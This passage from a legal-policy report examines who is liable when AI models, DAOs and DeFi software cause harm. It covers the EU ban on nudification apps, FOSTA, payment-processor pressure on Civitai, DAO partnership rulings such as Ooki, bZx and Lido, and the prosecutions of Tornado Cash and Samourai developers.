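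For hosts, the harder question is what counts as an "AI system". The AI Act treats weights without a user interface as a model, which becomes a system only when someone adds further components. A site with a button that runs the model offers a system, but a site that only stores an add-on file may not. The act also refers to supply in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives a file away. The European Commission could settle both points in its guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

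Supporters see the ban as overdue. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, said that nudification apps exist to humiliate and degrade people, overwhelmingly women. Others think the ban protects too few victims. Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's digital rights, told Tech Policy Press (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*) that having to show that the person is identifiable sets a significantly higher threshold for victims. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though regulators had hardly had time to act.

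### The experience with FOSTA

Congress has already narrowed Section 230 once to fight sexual exploitation. A 2018 law, FOSTA, made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let states prosecute websites, and let victims of sex trafficking sue them in some cases.

Websites reacted to FOSTA before anyone used it against them. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, and Reddit shut several forums. Federal agents used existing laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, having found that charges such as racketeering and money laundering worked well enough.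 It also reported that sites had moved abroad and the market had split among more of them, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence and locate victims.

Sex workers say they lost a way to find and screen clients. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, of the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling, surveyed 98 people online for a 2020 report. Nearly three-quarters reported more financial instability after the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey was small and reached people through activist networks, so it cannot show how common these harms were. The law also hurt people outside the sex trade, such as Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon who could no longer advertise on Craigslist after it closed the section he had used.

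Koszyk joined Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and others in challenging FOSTA as a violation of free speech. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against them in 2023 but read the law narrowly. It held that "promote or facilitate" means aiding and abetting prostitution, and does not cover campaigning for sex workers' rights or giving them safety advice. The ruling came five years after the sites had closed, and a website that fears prosecution cannot wait that long.

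FOSTA's supporters reply that Section 230 had left victims unable to sue the sites. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a suit against Backpage by three young women whom traffickers had advertised there while they were minors. The judges acknowledged the women's suffering but held that Section 230 blocked their claims. Supporters also point out that one prosecution is a poor measure of a law that persuades sites to change their behavior. This is fair, but it does not show that the sites removed the right material. A host can lose more from one trafficking case than it gains from many lawful advertisements, so it has reason to remove lawful ones too.

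British and EU lawmakers have avoided the worst of this problem by defining the forbidden generators fairly precisely and by tying a host's liability to what it knows about a file. A law that punished hosts for "facilitating" harmful AI would recreate the problem. Sites would probably delete anything close to what the law forbids, including models for medical illustration or nude art and the modified models that safety researchers exchange.

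### When a payment company acts

Payment companies can force a site to change even when no law prohibits its content. A site signs a contract with a processor, which works with a bank that must follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Any of these companies can usually end the relationship on short notice. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for certain reasons, so one bank's decision can lead others to refuse the same business. An entry lasts five years, and normally only the bank that made it can correct it.

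The site has little chance to object to a payment processor's demands, and its users have none. Under the DSA, someone whose model is removed can demand reasons and complain to the platform, but the platform can only answer that its processor insisted, and the processor owes the uploader nothing. According to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*, when Stripe, a large processor, dropped a wish-list service that many dominatrixes used, the service blamed an "unexpected policy change". Its users could only guess that a new ban on "fetish services" was the cause. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses reported a ban by Stripe, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Payment pressure has also affected video games on Itch.io.

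A government that lacks the power to ban something may try to restrict it through payment companies instead. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, and both did. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop, because an official may not use threats to suppress speech that he has no legal power to ban. A site can use this rule only if it can show official pressure, so it has no such claim if the companies act on their own judgment or after a newspaper report.

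Payment companies have reasons to be cautious. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman continue her suit against Visa for processing payments for the owner of Pornhub, which had shown a video of her as a 13-year-old. A company with millions of merchants can hardly investigate each of them, and nobody has a right to its services. Supporters of the payment companies' intervention at Civitai can also say that it achieved within weeks what public criticism had not. But a few companies made the decision in private, and the ban on models of real people included models whose subjects had agreed to them. Even a short notice period with written reasons would have let Civitai separate those models from the rest.

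### The fine-tune and its copies

In the shared fine-tune case, the sharing site is the most useful party to address. The poster can hide behind a screen name and the downloaders are scattered, but the site can remove the file for everyone at once. It can also suspend the account, keep its records for investigators, and warn people who look at the page. The site also helps many users find models that work, through its search box, ratings and sample images, and Civitai's customers can use Buzz to generate images without a GPU.

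The site's legal obligations depend on the harm the model causes. If the model makes nude pictures of real people, a British court could hold the site liable once it knows and does nothing, and an EU regulator could act if the file or the tool falls under the new ban. In the United States, Section 230 would probably block a victim's suit over the download, and the Take It Down Act would apply only to the pictures. If the model instead writes fraudulent emails or gives advice on weapons, none of the four sets of rules requires removal unless another law makes the file itself illegal. The site may still delete the model under its own terms of use, and most removals of such models will be voluntary.

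A copyright notice works faster than any of these, which makes it tempting to use for purposes other than protecting copyright. Meta sent one in 2023 against a GitHub project that helped people download its leaked Llama model, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. To dispute a notice, the poster must give a name and address and accept that a US court can hear the case. Few anonymous posters will do that, so even a notice with a weak legal basis may keep the file offline.

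The poster's payment company can cut off donations within a day. This would hurt someone who sells abusive models for a living, as the British government says some offenders do. It would not deter someone who posts models for amusement or to defy censorship, like the volunteers who moved the Civitai archive.

Once people share the model by torrent, nobody can delete it for everyone. The file sits on the computers of whoever keeps offering it, and no company has logs of the downloads. A host can still take down pages that point to the torrent, and a search engine can stop listing them. Individual users become easier to trace, and because they normally upload while they download, each may be supplying an illegal generator under British law. Police would have many suspects, but stopping any one of them would not stop the copying.

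Removing a model from the large sites, like blocking the sites themselves, mainly stops casual users. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people teaching one another to make deepfake porn at home as the legal risk of sharing it grows. An authority therefore gains most by acting in the first hours after a model is posted, while one site holds the only copy.

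### The training run and its storage

In the open training-run case, the storage company is also a host, but it has almost nothing to judge because it holds only corrections to an unfinished model, which mean nothing on their own. Anyone sending it a notice under the DSA would have to explain why the files are illegal now, and a prediction that the finished model will be dangerous does not meet that standard. In the United States, Section 230 would protect the company against most civil claims, regardless of what it knew about the run. The company can still close the accounts under its contract with the startup, and a call from a worried official might be enough to make it do so. The startup would have no more right of appeal than Civitai had.

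The offenses aimed at generators hardly apply. A text model like Covenant-72B does not generate images, and the makers of a general image model have not adapted it for abuse. If volunteers trained an image model and a company offered it in the EU without safeguards, the ban on systems with foreseeable abusive results could cover that company. Participants who only supplied computing power would be much harder to classify as providers.

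Payment pressure would also work less well on the training run than it did on Civitai. When Civitai lost its card processor, it promised customers cryptocurrency payments within a week, but it still removed every model depicting a real person to get card payments back. Ordinary customers evidently do not like paying in cryptocurrency. The participants in the training run already accept tokens, own expensive machines and know how to use an exchange, and card companies have no contracts with them. Exchanges could refuse to trade the token, but that would also cut off the network's users who are not in the run.

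After the training run, the startup needs a place to publish the weights, and a large model-sharing site could refuse to host them. The startup could then release them by torrent, or any participant with a full copy could do so without the startup's permission. Refusal would reduce the model's publicity and make it less convenient to download, but people who know it exists could still get it.

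## Treating the members of a leaderless organization as partners

A hosting or payment company is easy to sue because it is registered. The founders of a DAO often register nothing, some in the hope that this will leave no one to sue. US courts can still treat an unregistered group as a legal organization, and if the group runs a business, each member may owe everything the group owes. Since 2022, federal judges in California have applied these old rules to several DAOs.

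### Partnerships that nobody meant to form

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They need no contract or registration. Most other states have a similar rule. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. That partner must then try to recover the others' shares, which is hard if the others are anonymous. A company's shareholders, by contrast, can normally lose only what they invested.

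Partners have some protection from the partnership's creditors. New partners are not personally liable for debts that arose before they joined. A creditor generally needs a judgment against the individual partner, not just the partnership, and must try to collect from the partnership's assets first.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2023), Judge Larry Burns listed the usual evidence of a partnership: the members take part in managing the business, share its profits and losses, and contribute money, property or services. Taking part in management is nearly essential, but sharing profits is not required. California law presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the money is rent, loan repayment or pay for services.

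An unincorporated association is a broader category than a partnership. It covers any group that people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek profit. A plaintiff can sue the association in its own name, but that does not determine whether its members must pay. In California, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

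### Ooki DAO and the help chat

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, requires businesses that offer such trades to the public to register and check their customers' identities, but bZeroX did neither. In August 2021 the founders handed the software and its treasury to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) and dissolved the company. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

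In September 2022, the CFTC settled with the founders for a $250,000 penalty and, on the same day, sued the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated association. A plaintiff must deliver the court papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no office or officers. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method (Winston & Strawn, *DAOs Watch Out*, 2024). Members had evidently seen the papers, since they discussed the case online. At the judge's request, the CFTC also served the two founders.

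Nobody came to court to defend the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, suggested in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that people stayed away because appearing for Ooki DAO would have identified them as members and might have made them personally liable. With no one defending the case, Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) orders the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its web pages, and permanently bans it from trading. It also requires US web hosts and domain registrars to remove those pages once they receive notice of the order.

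The CFTC (2023) called the default judgment against Ooki DAO a "sweeping victory" and a precedent, because the judge had held that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. But a default judgment is a weak precedent, since the judge heard no defense and took the CFTC's factual claims as true. The judgment also isn't evidence that anyone paid. It names only the DAO, so the CFTC would have to bring another case to take a voter's savings. The order to web companies was easier to enforce. *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a 2024 proposal to the members of another DAO, reports that the order led to "successful takedowns" of Ooki's sites. The proposal's backers had a reason to stress this danger, because they wanted money for lawyers.

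### The hacked users of bZx

Users of the same software brought the second case. In November 2021 a hacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malware, obtained the developer's private keys and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. The DAO voted for a compensation plan, but the users said it would take thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued the DAO's alleged partners for negligence.

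In March 2023 Burns ruled that the case could proceed. Token holders could propose and vote on how to spend the treasury, including on payments to themselves, which made them look like co-owners. The defendants objected that treating holders as partners would expose every one of them to unlimited liability and radically change partnership law. Burns disagreed, noting that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability, and quoted Kistner's remark about regulators.

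Burns treated anyone who held a token as a partner. Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case because they had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. Doing important work for a DAO was not enough to make a company a partner. Burns dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, which ran the trading platform at the time of the hack, because the users had not alleged that it held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared in its profits.

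### Which of Lido's investors looked like partners

Lido DAO pools people's ether and puts it up as collateral with computer operators who help confirm Ethereum's transactions. It keeps 5% of the rewards, pays the operators 5% and passes the rest to the depositors. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island, and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so Samuels also sued four US investment firms as Lido's partners.

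Lido's token holders had learned from Ooki's default. They voted to fund a company called Dolphin with up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar per unit, to argue in court that Lido was not a legal entity. Dolphin told the judge that Lido was only software and its votes were mere "polls". In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) was not persuaded, because Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had allegedly hired more than 70 people. Even if anyone could run a copy of the code, Samuels was suing the people who ran one copy as a business.

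The investment firms also objected that a person normally becomes a partner only if all the existing partners agree, while anyone can buy a token on an exchange. Chhabria answered that partners may change this rule, even by an unspoken agreement, and that Lido's founders had apparently done so when they designed the DAO. If other judges agree, a permissionless network can be a partnership even though it admits strangers without approval.

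Chhabria then looked at what each firm had allegedly done. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and, by Lido's own account, contributed research and code. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. He found that both were plausibly partners. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it was also plausibly a partner because it had voted to sell itself more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active. Robot Ventures had bought an unknown number of tokens and praised the project. Chhabria dismissed the claim against it because nothing in the complaint showed that it helped run Lido.

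This ruling came in November 2024, before either side had gathered evidence. It lets the case proceed but does not bind other courts (DL News). The remaining firms later asked to move the dispute to private arbitration, but Chhabria's court refused in September 2025 because they had waited too long (Donoho, 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*). The Ninth Circuit (2025) reached the same result the next month in a similar suit over another DAO, noting that Andreessen Horowitz had first tried to have the case dismissed. Neither arbitration ruling decided who the partners were.

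### The small holder who voted once

The three cases used different tests for who belongs to a DAO.

| Approach | Large holder who helps run the DAO | Small holder who voted once | Small holder who never voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, for Ooki | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Burns, for bZx | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Samuels's theory, which Chhabria allowed for Lido | Partner | Probably not a partner | Not a partner |

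One of the CFTC's own commissioners dissented from its test. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, agreed that a DAO must obey the law but objected to punishing people merely for being members. She imagined two token holders, only one of whom votes on a single proposal unrelated to the law. Under the test, only the voter becomes liable for every violation by the DAO. This discourages voting, even by people who want the DAO to comply.

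Mersinger also thought the CFTC lacked the authority to hold members liable for voting. Congress had specified three situations in which a person is liable for someone else's violation of the Commodity Exchange Act: the violator is their agent, they willfully helped, or they control the violator. The CFTC had instead relied on state-law cases between private parties, including one about a broken leg. She would have held the founders liable for aiding and abetting, since they had set up the DAO to continue the same illegal business. This would have covered both founders without making anyone liable just for voting.

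ForkLog reported that after the Lido ruling, Miles Jennings, the top lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable for what other members do. The ruling does not go that far, because Robot's public praise for Lido did not make it a partner. Jennings also had a stake in the case, since his employer was a defendant. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Eric Goldman, a law professor with no such stake, also sees potentially limitless liability for people who buy tokens on an exchange.

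Plaintiffs have sued founders and investment firms, and none of these rulings ordered an ordinary token holder to pay. But someone who owns a house and a few tokens cannot know whether a plaintiff will sue them, and under Burns's test they cannot avoid the risk by not voting.

### Registering the group

The usual reply is that a DAO's members can avoid partners' liability by registering the organization. Chhabria observed that partners can choose a structure that limits it. This is a good answer to founders who chose the DAO form to escape the law, but it is less help to someone who buys a token later and cannot register the group alone. That buyer can at least hold the tokens through their own company, so that only the company's assets are at risk.

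Several states offer DAOs a "wrapper", a registered or recognized legal entity. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions Wyoming's law on DAO limited liability companies and Utah's DAO Act. In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups that do not want to become a company. A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can own property, run a business and be sued in its own name, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they belong. It may pay members reasonable amounts for their work but may not pay dividends. Jennings ended his warning about the Lido ruling with "It's time to DUNA." *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* reports that a similar bill died in the California legislature.

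A wrapper also helps the authorities, because it gives them an organization to sue that is likely to appear in court and defend itself. Victims may do worse, since they can usually collect only what the wrapped DAO owns. Members are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Wrappers are unlikely to attract people who organize without leaders specifically so that no one has to answer to regulators.

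### Hobbyists who swap fine-tunes

The shared fine-tune case almost certainly involves no partnership. The poster works alone and keeps the donations. People who download the model, or merge it into their own, have no shared treasury and no say in what the others do, so they do not co-own a business.

By contrast, three people who sold subscriptions to harmful fine-tunes and split the income would be partners, even if they knew one another only by screen name. A victim who identified one of them could demand full compensation from that person. A named chat group that makes no money might be an unincorporated association, but in California its members would not owe its debts just because they belonged. A lawsuit against the group could still lead to an order to take down its web pages, like the one against Ooki.

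### Issuer, validator, contributor and holder

The open training-run case is closer to a business. Participants contribute machines and work, and the network pays them in tokens that rise in value if the project succeeds. But as long as the startup chooses the data and settings, the participants have little part in management, and most claims would be against the startup, whose shareholders have limited liability.

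After the startup, the token issuers are the most likely partners. The people who hold the network's upgrade keys make decisions together, and if they also profit from the token, they look like co-owners. However, their business may be the whole network rather than this run. If one person actually controls every key, as Dare alleged of Bittensor, the keys are not evidence of a partnership, which requires at least two people.

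A validator that only runs the startup's scoring software provides a service. In Samuels, the court did not treat the operators who confirm transactions for Lido as partners in Lido, although they receive 5% of the rewards. A validator with a large stake that also helps decide the scoring rules or the data looks more like Paradigm.

Compute contributors have a good defense because their tokens are pay for accepted work, not a share of the profits, and because, like Leveragebox, they keep the system running without managing it. But the tokens may carry votes, in which case a contributor could become a partner under Burns's test by receiving them. Someone who merely buys and holds tokens would be a partner only under the same test, and only if the tokens give a say in the run.

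The harder version of the case, in which the startup dissolves and token holders vote on the settings, closely resembles bZx. The holders could argue that giving away a model is not a business for profit. That is plausible if the treasury earns nothing, but Lido had never paid its holders a profit, and Chhabria thought their hope of making money was enough. If the voters then added 10,000 pirated books to the training data and a court found infringement, they would owe at least $7.5 million, based on the legal minimum of $750 per work. The copyright owners could try to collect all of it from the one voter they can find. A DUNA would protect that voter from liability based on membership alone, but it needs at least 100 members, and the compute contributors might be too few to form one by themselves. At least 70 IDs took part in Covenant-72B.

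Partnership law spreads an existing liability among members, so it doesn't help an authority that only fears what the finished model will do. If the organization has paid a sanctioned group, there may be a civil penalty, but Mersinger's objection would apply to any agency that tried to collect it from voters merely because they were members. The threat of liability could also make the run harder to stop, because cautious participants who wanted to vote for a halt might abstain for fear of becoming partners. That would leave the decision to anonymous holders whom creditors are unlikely to find.

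## Rules for decentralized finance: control tests and the prosecution of software authors

Financial regulation applies earlier than partnership law, which makes people pay after something has gone wrong. It requires certain businesses to register, check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and it punishes those that don't, even if nobody has lost money. In decentralized finance (DeFi), it is hard to find someone to carry out these duties, because people trade, lend and send cryptocurrency through smart contracts instead of a bank or broker. Regulators have responded with control tests, which assign duties to whoever can change, stop or profit from a system, whatever its founders call it. US prosecutors have gone further and charged programmers whose software moved money the programmers could not control.

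### Who counts as the operator

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, regulates money transmitters, which accept money from one person and pass it to another. Its 2019 guidance distinguishes services from tools. A company that takes in customers' cryptocurrency, mixes it and pays it out is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies mixing software is not, because customers use the software to move their own money. For companies that offer wallets, FinCEN considers who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner interacts with the blockchain directly, and whether the company has total independent control over the money.

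The guidance is less clear about smart contracts. If a program accepts and transmits value, its owners or operators can be money transmitters even if they earn nothing. FinCEN did not explain whether a programmer who has given up the power to change the program but still runs a website for it is an "operator".

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses a wider test. Under its 2021 guidance, the creators, owners and operators of a DeFi service may have the duties of a financial business if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over it. Signs of this include the power to set fees or other parameters, income from the service, and a continuing relationship with its users, even through a smart contract. FATF cannot fine anyone, so governments must write the standard into their own laws and decide how much influence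 is "sufficient". The law firm Croke Fairchild expects the wide definition to cause trouble for American developers who do business abroad (*The (Non)Decentralized Trading Protocol*, 2026).

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 requires companies that exchange or store cryptocurrency for others to get authorization from a national regulator. Its preamble excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", but includes services that are only partly decentralized and people who control a service indirectly. The regulation does not define "fully", so a developer with immutable smart contracts and a company-run website cannot tell from the text whether the exemption applies.

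### The tests in the CLARITY Act

The most detailed tests are in a bill that has not passed, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, known as the CLARITY Act. It treats a trading program as "non-decentralized" if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A person, or a group acting together, has the authority to control the program or materially change how it works.
- The program does not run solely on published rules written into its source code.
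- A person or group can use the program itself to block users.

Croke Fairchild gives examples of each condition. A company that holds a key to upgrade the contracts meets the first, as does a small group that can change the settings without a vote. A program can meet the second if a company supplies prices from outside the blockchain. The third covers contracts that reject anyone on a sanctions list that a group maintains. It does not cover a website that blocks the same people, because they can still reach the program by another route.

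A program that meets any of these conditions could have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and meet anti-money-laundering requirements. A revised text from September 2026 added registration with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). The bill exempts people who only validate transactions, supply computing or run similar infrastructure, as well as voting systems that have transparent rules and are not controlled by any person or group. A summary from the office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the Republicans behind the bill, adds that limited emergency powers against hackers do not count as control if no single actor dominates them.

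A separate test covers a network's tokens. The SEC would write rules on when a network is under "coordinated control". One sign would be that a person, or a group under common control, can unilaterally change the system or censor its users. Another would be that the person or group holds more than 49% of the tokens or votes. If the network is under coordinated control, the founders and other large holders would face limits on selling their tokens.

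| Test | Upgrade keys | Fees or profits | Website | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, 2019 | Matter if they give control of customers' money | Not required | Not enough alone | Matter if they give control of customers' money |
| FATF, 2021 | Sign of control | Sign of control | Can show a continuing relationship with users | Can show influence |
| EU regulation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
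| CLARITY, trading programs | Enough alone | Not part of the test | Blocking users there does not count | A voting system that nobody controls is exempt |
| CLARITY, tokens | One sign of control | Only special privileges written into the code | Not listed | More than 49% is one sign of control |

The CLARITY tests are easier to apply than "sufficient influence", because a programmer can check who holds a key. But they would also reward developers for giving up the ability to block criminals. Croke Fairchild advises clients to make contracts immutable where possible and to keep sanctions checks out of them. The ruling against the Treasury in *Van Loon* created a similar incentive. Supporters of the tests can reply that anyone able to block criminals can also block lawful users, and should therefore answer to a regulator.

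The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026). The vote was 49–50, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026). The Block reported that the biggest unresolved dispute was over how to deal with President Trump's own cryptocurrency fortune. Since the bill's treatment of DeFi was not the main obstacle, the control tests could return in a later bill.

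### The crime of unlicensed money transmitting

For now, the boundary depends largely on Section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which sets a maximum of five years in prison for running an unlicensed business that transfers "funds on behalf of the public by any and all means". A business counts as unlicensed if it lacks a license that a state requires, has failed to register with FinCEN, or moves money that the defendant knows comes from a crime or will support one. A business with every license could still meet the third condition.

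The main dispute is about what it means to transfer money. Michael Lewellen, a Texas programmer who sued to find out whether he could publish his own software, argues that nobody can transfer something they do not hold. His lawyers' brief, *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026), traces how the Justice Department came to disagree. From 2023, the department prosecuted developers of "non-custodial" software, which leaves users in control of their own money, and argued that the statute does not require the business to control the funds. In a 2024 filing, prosecutors gave the example of a frying pan, which transfers heat to food without controlling the heat.

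When prosecutors consulted FinCEN officials about the program Samourai Wallet, the officials said that under FinCEN's guidance it would not qualify as a money services business, because it never took custody of anyone's cryptocurrency. Prosecutors brought the case anyway, and later told a court that the guidance had never made custody a requirement. Prosecutors could therefore still charge a programmer who had relied on FinCEN, the agency in charge of registration.

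### United States v. Storm

In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, two founders of the mixer Tornado Cash, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm could not move or freeze money in the immutable pools, so the prosecutors relied on what the founders still ran and earned. The founders paid for and controlled a website that made the pools easier to use, and they promoted the service. In 2022 they blocked sanctioned addresses on the website, but people using those addresses could still reach the pools without it.

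The DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, summarizes both sides in its update *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that the mixer had processed more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned its founders over $12 million, and that the founders kept running and promoting it although they knew criminals used it. The defense replied that Storm had no agreement with any criminal, did not profit from the misuse and had no control over the program when criminals used it.

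Judge Katherine Polk Failla let the case go to trial in 2024. According to Norris and colleagues, she held that the Section 1960 offense does not require control of the money. It was enough that Storm had created and marketed the software, and had paid for and controlled an optional website. On this reading, making the contracts immutable protects a developer from sanctions on the code but not from prosecution for the business around it.

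Federal charging policy changed before the trial. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, criticized "regulation by prosecution" in a memo and told prosecutors not to charge licensing or registration violations in cryptocurrency cases unless the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. A month later, the New York prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register. They kept the claim that he had knowingly helped move criminal money, an accusation the memo did not cover.

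On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, on the theory that the business moved criminal money. The jurors could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. In September, Storm asked Judge Failla to overturn the conviction and acquit him on all counts, arguing that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it.

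DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* describes the April 2026 hearing. Judge Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor, Ben Arad, said it was not, but he appeared to suggest that merely maintaining it was. He reasoned that a mixer hides criminal money better when it also holds a lot of clean money, so even serving law-abiding users could be an attempt to help launderers. Failla told him, "You were doing better before you started talking." Arad was right about how mixers work, but his argument would let prosecutors use the honest users of any privacy tool as evidence against its maker.

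That month, Storm's lawyers also pointed the judge to *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat an internet provider's knowledge of piracy as intent to promote it. *Cox* is most useful to Storm on the two undecided charges, where prosecutors must prove that he joined an agreement to launder money or evade sanctions. It helps less with the conviction, because Section 1960 expressly covers knowing that the money is tied to crime, while *Cox* interpreted a copyright statute that does not mention people who help infringers. The conviction can also rest on an agreement among the founders to run the business, so prosecutors do not need to prove one with the hackers.

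In late August 2026, with the request for acquittal still undecided, Failla set a retrial on the two remaining charges for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm complained of a double standard, because court documents showed that Chainalysis, the firm that helped trace the transactions for the government, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. This shows that many people can play a part in such a service and that much depends on which of them prosecutors choose to charge, although it does not excuse Storm if he broke the law.

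### Samourai, Pertsev and Bitcoin Fog

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who created Samourai Wallet, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that carried criminal money. They were sentenced to five and four years in prison, respectively. Like Tornado Cash's users, Samourai's users kept the keys to their own funds, but Rodriguez and Hill ran a central server that coordinated the mixing. They could have switched it off, whereas Storm could not switch off Tornado Cash's pools. Because they pleaded guilty, no appeals court reviewed whether software that never holds money can transmit it.

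In the Netherlands, a court convicted a third Tornado Cash founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held the founders responsible for building a tool with no effective barrier against criminal money, so it was no defense that the tool had become unstoppable. They did not need to decide whether Pertsev ran a money transmitter. Their reasoning treats giving up control as part of the wrongdoing, whereas the CLARITY Act would make it a way to qualify for an exemption. Pertsev is appealing, according to DL News.

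Bitcoin Fog is the easiest of these cases to fit into the law. Its customers sent bitcoin to addresses that the service controlled and trusted it to pay them back from other addresses, so it was a money transmitter even on FinCEN's narrow reading. A jury convicted its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction in September 2026. The court found enough evidence to link Sterlingov to the service and to justify a trial in that city. Sterlingov's defense was that he had not run Bitcoin Fog, so his case does not settle what happens to people who write software without holding anyone's money.

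### Lewellen's unpublished program

Lewellen has finished but not released Pharos, a program that lets people raise money for a cause. Supporters send cryptocurrency to an immutable smart contract, which pays the recipient if the campaign reaches its target by the deadline and otherwise returns the money. The program hides supporters' addresses from the public. Lewellen would maintain a website for it and receive a fixed fee from successful campaigns. He says he could not register as a money transmitter even if he wanted to, because he would have no way to learn who the supporters were.

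Lewellen sued in January 2025 for a declaration that publishing Pharos would be legal. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026 because he had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, and it did not decide what Section 1960 means. The judge considered the core conduct in the Storm and Samourai cases to be money laundering, which Lewellen does not plan, and wrote that "similarity of the tools does not establish similarity of conduct". Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which decided *Van Loon*. The suit first named Attorney General Merrick Garland, continued as *Lewellen v. Bondi*, and now names Blanche, as acting attorney general.

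Norris and colleagues argue that the threat is real because the government's reading of the statute covers Pharos. Lewellen's plans include counterparts to Storm's website, marketing and income, and under that reading it does not matter that he would never control the money. If criminals used Pharos, prosecutors could argue that he had deliberately avoided finding out, as they did against Sterlingov. The government also told the Texas court that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute", because it knew too little about the program. Lewellen's lawyers say the fear of prosecution discourages programmers from developing new tools. The evidence for this comes mainly from people in the industry, and nobody has counted the abandoned projects. But two senators from opposite parties, Lummis and Ron Wyden, wrote that the government's approach made it hard for ordinary Americans to know their legal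 obligations.

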